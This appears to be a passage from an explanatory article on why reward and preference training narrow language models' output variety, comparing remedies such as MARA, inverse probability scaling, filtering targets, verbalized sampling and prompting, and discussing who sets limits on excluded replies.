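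The tuned models were about as capable as base models on standard tests and generally worse than assistants. They also often ignored precise instructions such as "in five words". When people judged responses to two sets of open-ended requests, Spectrum Tuning gave more usable variety than the base model on one set and about the same on the other, which had more requests with precise instructions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving one best answer and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

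### Giving rare answers a larger reward

Reward training needs a different remedy, because its usual objective favours the highest-scoring reply. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimum gives every sufficiently good reply the same probability. Their method, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), needs a threshold τ for what counts as good. In each batch, the software picks as its anchor z the good reply that the starting model q₀ considers most likely. It leaves rewards below the threshold unchanged and replaces the others with

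r′(a) = r(z) + β · log( q₀(z) / q₀(a) )

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The less likely a good reply was at the start, the larger its reward. Under the usual objective, a reply's probability is proportional to q₀(a) · exp(r′(a)/β), and for every good reply this comes to q₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

Suppose the starting model sends the mistaken reply "Another day, then" 10 per cent of the time and divides the rest between the four acceptable replies in the human proportions. Each acceptable reply has a reward of 1 and the mistake has a reward of 0. With "No problem" (A) as the anchor and β = 0.1, the rewards for the acceptable replies become 1 for A, 1.05 for "Thanks for letting me know" (B), 1.12 for "See you soon" (C) and 1.23 for "Take your time" (D). At the optimum, the mistake's share falls to about one in 400,000 and the four acceptable replies split the rest equally.

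MARA therefore makes the replies equally common instead of restoring the human rates. Its target has an effective number of 4, compared with 2.7 for people, and D becomes five times as common as it should be. MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold, which turns a ranking standard into a pass/fail one.

In the experiment where a model had to output 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs avoided collapse and produced both numbers about equally often. The results were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat. The better version of MARA raised the average number of functionally different responses per prompt to 4.62, compared with 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO. It also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that wasn't used in its training. But diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 before training to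 0.193 with either method.

Inverse probability scaling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, divides a reply's reward by how often that reply appears. The software generates a group of replies, calculates the share p̂(a) of each one and uses the reward

r′(a) = r(a) / max( p̂(a), ε )

The floor ε prevents very large rewards for rare replies. In a group of 16 replies with eight As, five Bs, two Cs and one D, all with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards without a floor would be 2 for A, 3.2 for B, 8 for C and 16 for D. With a floor of 0.2, C and D would both get 5.

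Dividing by the share cancels the advantage that common replies have in ordinary reward training. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities end up proportional to the original rewards. If A has a reward of 1.2 and the others have 1, A ends up with 29 per cent, whereas the usual objective at β = 0.1 would give it 88 per cent. But the target now depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from each of these rewards would give A all the probability, though it wouldn't change the usual optimum. Unacceptable replies also need a reward of exactly zero, because a thousand bad replies with a reward of 0.01 each would together get more probability than the four good ones.

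The large gains on HypoSpace described earlier depended on the settings. On the causal problems, the method needed groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2 for its best result. With groups of four, it recovered only 18 per cent of the correct solutions, barely more than ordinary GRPO. The software must also detect when two replies are the same, which is easy for causal diagrams but difficult for essays, almost all of which would count as unique.

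Both research groups also tested their methods on designing drug molecules, using REINVENT, an established program, as the baseline. On one task, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 5,433 to 5,635, which is within the variation between runs. Sinha and colleagues report a rise from 1 to 1,478 on a task with the same name and threshold. They allowed fewer evaluations, but this doesn't explain why REINVENT found only one such molecule in 5,000 evaluations, when in the MARA experiments it found its first 100 after about 1,400. The setups must have differed in some other way, so the size of the improvement Sinha and colleagues report is doubtful.

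### Keeping the starting model's proportions

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) aim for the filtered model that Dymetman, a co-author, later analysed. For the starting model in the MARA example, this target removes the mistake and gives the four replies their human shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent.

Since ordinary reward training tends to miss this target, the researchers changed how training approaches it. If p is the target and q the current model, each answer receives a training signal of

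(p(a) / q(a))^(1 − α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. The setting α determines how much the signal depends on an answer's probability. Suppose the current model sends A 80 per cent of the time and D 1 per cent of the time, compared with targets of 50 and 5. At α = 0.25, the signal is −0.30 for A and +2.34 for D, so training strongly favours the neglected reply. At α = 0.999, both signals are within 0.002 of zero. A wrong answer gets −1 at either setting. With α close to 1, training therefore does little more than separate right answers from wrong ones, and the correction for neglected answers almost disappears.

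The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and tested it on 200 new problems. At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than models trained with any of the other methods, and was more likely than the starting model to succeed at the first attempt. With α near 1, it did about as well at the first attempt as a model given ordinary reward training, but could no longer solve many of the hardest problems within 256 attempts. Only three problems became unsolvable in this way at α = 0.25. On one problem the researchers examined closely, a model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times.

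Kruszewski and colleagues blame lost variety on the divergence that training minimises, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum with either direction of KL divergence. Both can be right, because a real model may be unable to represent the target, or its training may stall before reaching it. The Lean experiment shows that the choice of divergence matters in practice but doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one starting model, and only on proofs.

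They also tested simpler ways to preserve variety. Rewarding a group of attempts for containing at least one correct proof increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts but hardly changed first-attempt success. A strong KL penalty, or a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, improved first-attempt success with little change in the number solved in 256 attempts. For preference training, Lanchantin and colleagues proposed choosing pairs in which the preferred response is good but rare and the rejected one is poor but common.

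The table compares the targets in the four-reply example when all acceptable replies have the same reward. The last column assumes that earlier training has narrowed the starting model's range of replies.

| Method | Starting from 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | Starting from 88 / 7 / 4 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 88 / 7 / 4 / 1 |
| MARA | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

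None of these methods can recover the human shares once the starting model has lost them. To recover them, a developer has to find out the shares p(a). She could then set each reply's reward to β · log(p(a)/q₀(a)), which makes p the optimum. But if she has a large sample of people's replies, fine-tuning on it with cross-entropy has the same target and is much simpler.

### When people want different things

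If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, training with a single reward for everyone can lead the model to produce A 98 per cent of the time, as we saw earlier. A developer who knows which annotator made each judgement can instead train a reward model that takes the person or group as an input, and then a language model that takes the same input.

Suppose the 60 per cent always prefer A and the 40 per cent always prefer B. The model will learn to send A for the first group and B for the second. When the group is unknown, the software can pick one at random in proportion to its size, which restores the 60/40 split. Reward training still concentrates the model's replies within each group, but this does no harm because the people in a group agree.

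The remedy fails when the variation is within each person, as in the town of mixers, rather than between people, as in the town of fixed habits. If every annotator prefers A on 60 per cent of occasions, each one's separate reward will have the same small gap between A and B, and training at β = 0.1 will again produce A 98 per cent of the time for everybody.

Conditioning on groups also flattens the differences inside them, and conditioning on individuals requires data about each person. Spectrum Tuning trains a model to use a few of a person's earlier answers, supplied in the prompt, as that data. On World Values Survey questions, the tuned models predicted individuals' answers correctly 42 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 41 per cent for the usual assistants. The tuned models' confidence also matched their accuracy much more closely. The average gap between the two was about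 22 percentage points for the Gemma assistant and under 1 for the tuned version. This matters for variety because a model that assigns too much probability to one answer will sample the others too rarely.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users usually can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured annotators' typicality bias, proposed verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, and software picks one according to those probabilities.

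The researchers argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for a joke, it tends to give one particular joke, but a typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, requesting a distribution, which they call verbalized sampling, produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response. Separate tests found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models benefited more. In a preference-trained model from the Tülu 3 family, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept about a quarter.

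Verbalized sampling takes more compute because the model has to write five responses to supply one. The probabilities the model states may also be wrong, as GPT-4o's were for American opinion. The method is therefore better suited to brainstorming than to estimating how many people hold a view.

### Can prompting restore what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that the loss of variety comes from what the models learned. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place, and called for changes to training. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to rule out fixes applied when a model is used, since the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about others. They also reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected and found no sign that the method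 increases diversity.

To test prompting, the researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, using a plain request and five rewordings chosen in advance. One rewording asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés. Another told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

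Every rewording increased diversity as measured by embeddings. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of a model's responses, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in, from 17.4 to 28.9. This increase can't be due to longer responses, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The evidence for new ideas is weaker. A language model sorted the responses by their central idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the responses that could be sorted to about 35. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of responses that didn't fit any idea roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45. Some of these may have been original and others incoherent, but the researchers didn't assess quality.

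Neither study shows whether prompting can restore the diversity that training removed. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and compared the results with the base model, but they didn't ask for variety, so their experiment can't show that no prompt would help. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for variety but had no base models or people to compare with, so they showed only that prompting can raise diversity.

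Springer and colleagues provide more conclusive evidence, because they compared prompts on assistants with up to 72 billion parameters and included the base models. They asked the assistants to brainstorm before writing a story, or to write several different stories in one response. Both prompts increased variety, especially the second, but neither closed the gap. On the available evidence, prompting can recover a substantial part of the lost variety, but not all of it.

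The variety it recovers may also differ from the variety in what people do. Most people may well compare time to a river, but a model that has to avoid clichés won't. A novelist may want this, but a researcher simulating the public would do better to fine-tune a model on people's answers.

### Variation that shouldn't be preserved

People also make mistakes, insult one another and give dangerous advice. If one person in 1,000 replies cruelly to a colleague who is late, a model that copies the population faithfully will give about 1,000 cruel replies in a million such conversations. An assistant's developers have good reason to prevent this, even if the model then represents human behaviour less accurately.

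A pass/fail standard is enough to exclude such replies, so excluding them doesn't require ranking the remaining behaviour. Filtering builds this standard into the target, MARA applies it through a threshold, and inverse probability scaling applies it if unacceptable replies get zero reward. Whether to exclude mistakes too depends, as we saw earlier, on whether the model is meant to assist people or to predict them.

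The limit depends on the accuracy of the checker that applies it. If the checker wrongly passes the cruel reply, filtering keeps it at one in 1,000, but MARA and inverse probability scaling treat it as a fifth acceptable reply, so their targets raise it to one in five. Training may never reach that target if the model doesn't produce the reply, but methods that equalise answers still need stricter checking than methods that preserve proportions. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward doesn't penalise it enough. They recommend toxicity filters for molecules and safeguards against harmful output for language models.

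A checker can also reject correct replies, which removes legitimate variety. If it mistakes half of the "Take your time" replies for sarcasm, their share drops from 5 per cent to 2.6. Balagopalan and colleagues found that filters built from annotators' descriptions of features are stricter than people's own verdicts, so such filters would tend to make this kind of mistake.

Preserving variety can also weaken the limit. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their method keeps more of its original diversity but follows the checker less strictly. A failed proof harms nobody, but they note that this could be more worrying in a model that has to follow rules of conduct. For dangerous requests, a developer could accept less variety in training or run the checker on every response before a user sees it.

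### Who sets the limit

The developer usually decides whose behaviour the model learns to imitate, through the guidelines she writes, the annotators she hires and the approval threshold she picks. Even the threshold, which seems technical, can exclude some people's behaviour. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators consider "Take your time" acceptable. A rule requiring majority approval would exclude it, while a rule that rejects replies only when at least 80 per cent object would keep it. The second rule protects manners that only a minority accepts, but it would also admit a reply that three quarters of annotators find offensive.

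A developer doesn't need one rule for every kind of output. Instructions for making a weapon can harm people who never use the system, so neither a user's consent nor wide approval among annotators is enough to justify them. Whether a reply sounds curt mostly concerns the sender and the recipient, so the developer could let users or local communities decide, and an office might ban D while a group of friends keeps it.

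Users can choose only from what the developer makes available. Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to their base models, which tend to be easier than assistants to steer towards a particular person. They leave open whether a company can offer models that follow many perspectives and match real populations while keeping its safety limits.

Kruszewski and colleagues recommend that developers state openly which target distribution they have chosen, so that others can hold them to account. A developer who uses filtering could publish the checker's rule and how often it rejects text from different groups. Speakers of a dialect could then see that the checker rejects their ordinary replies more often than other people's, but they would still need a way to make the developer change the rule.
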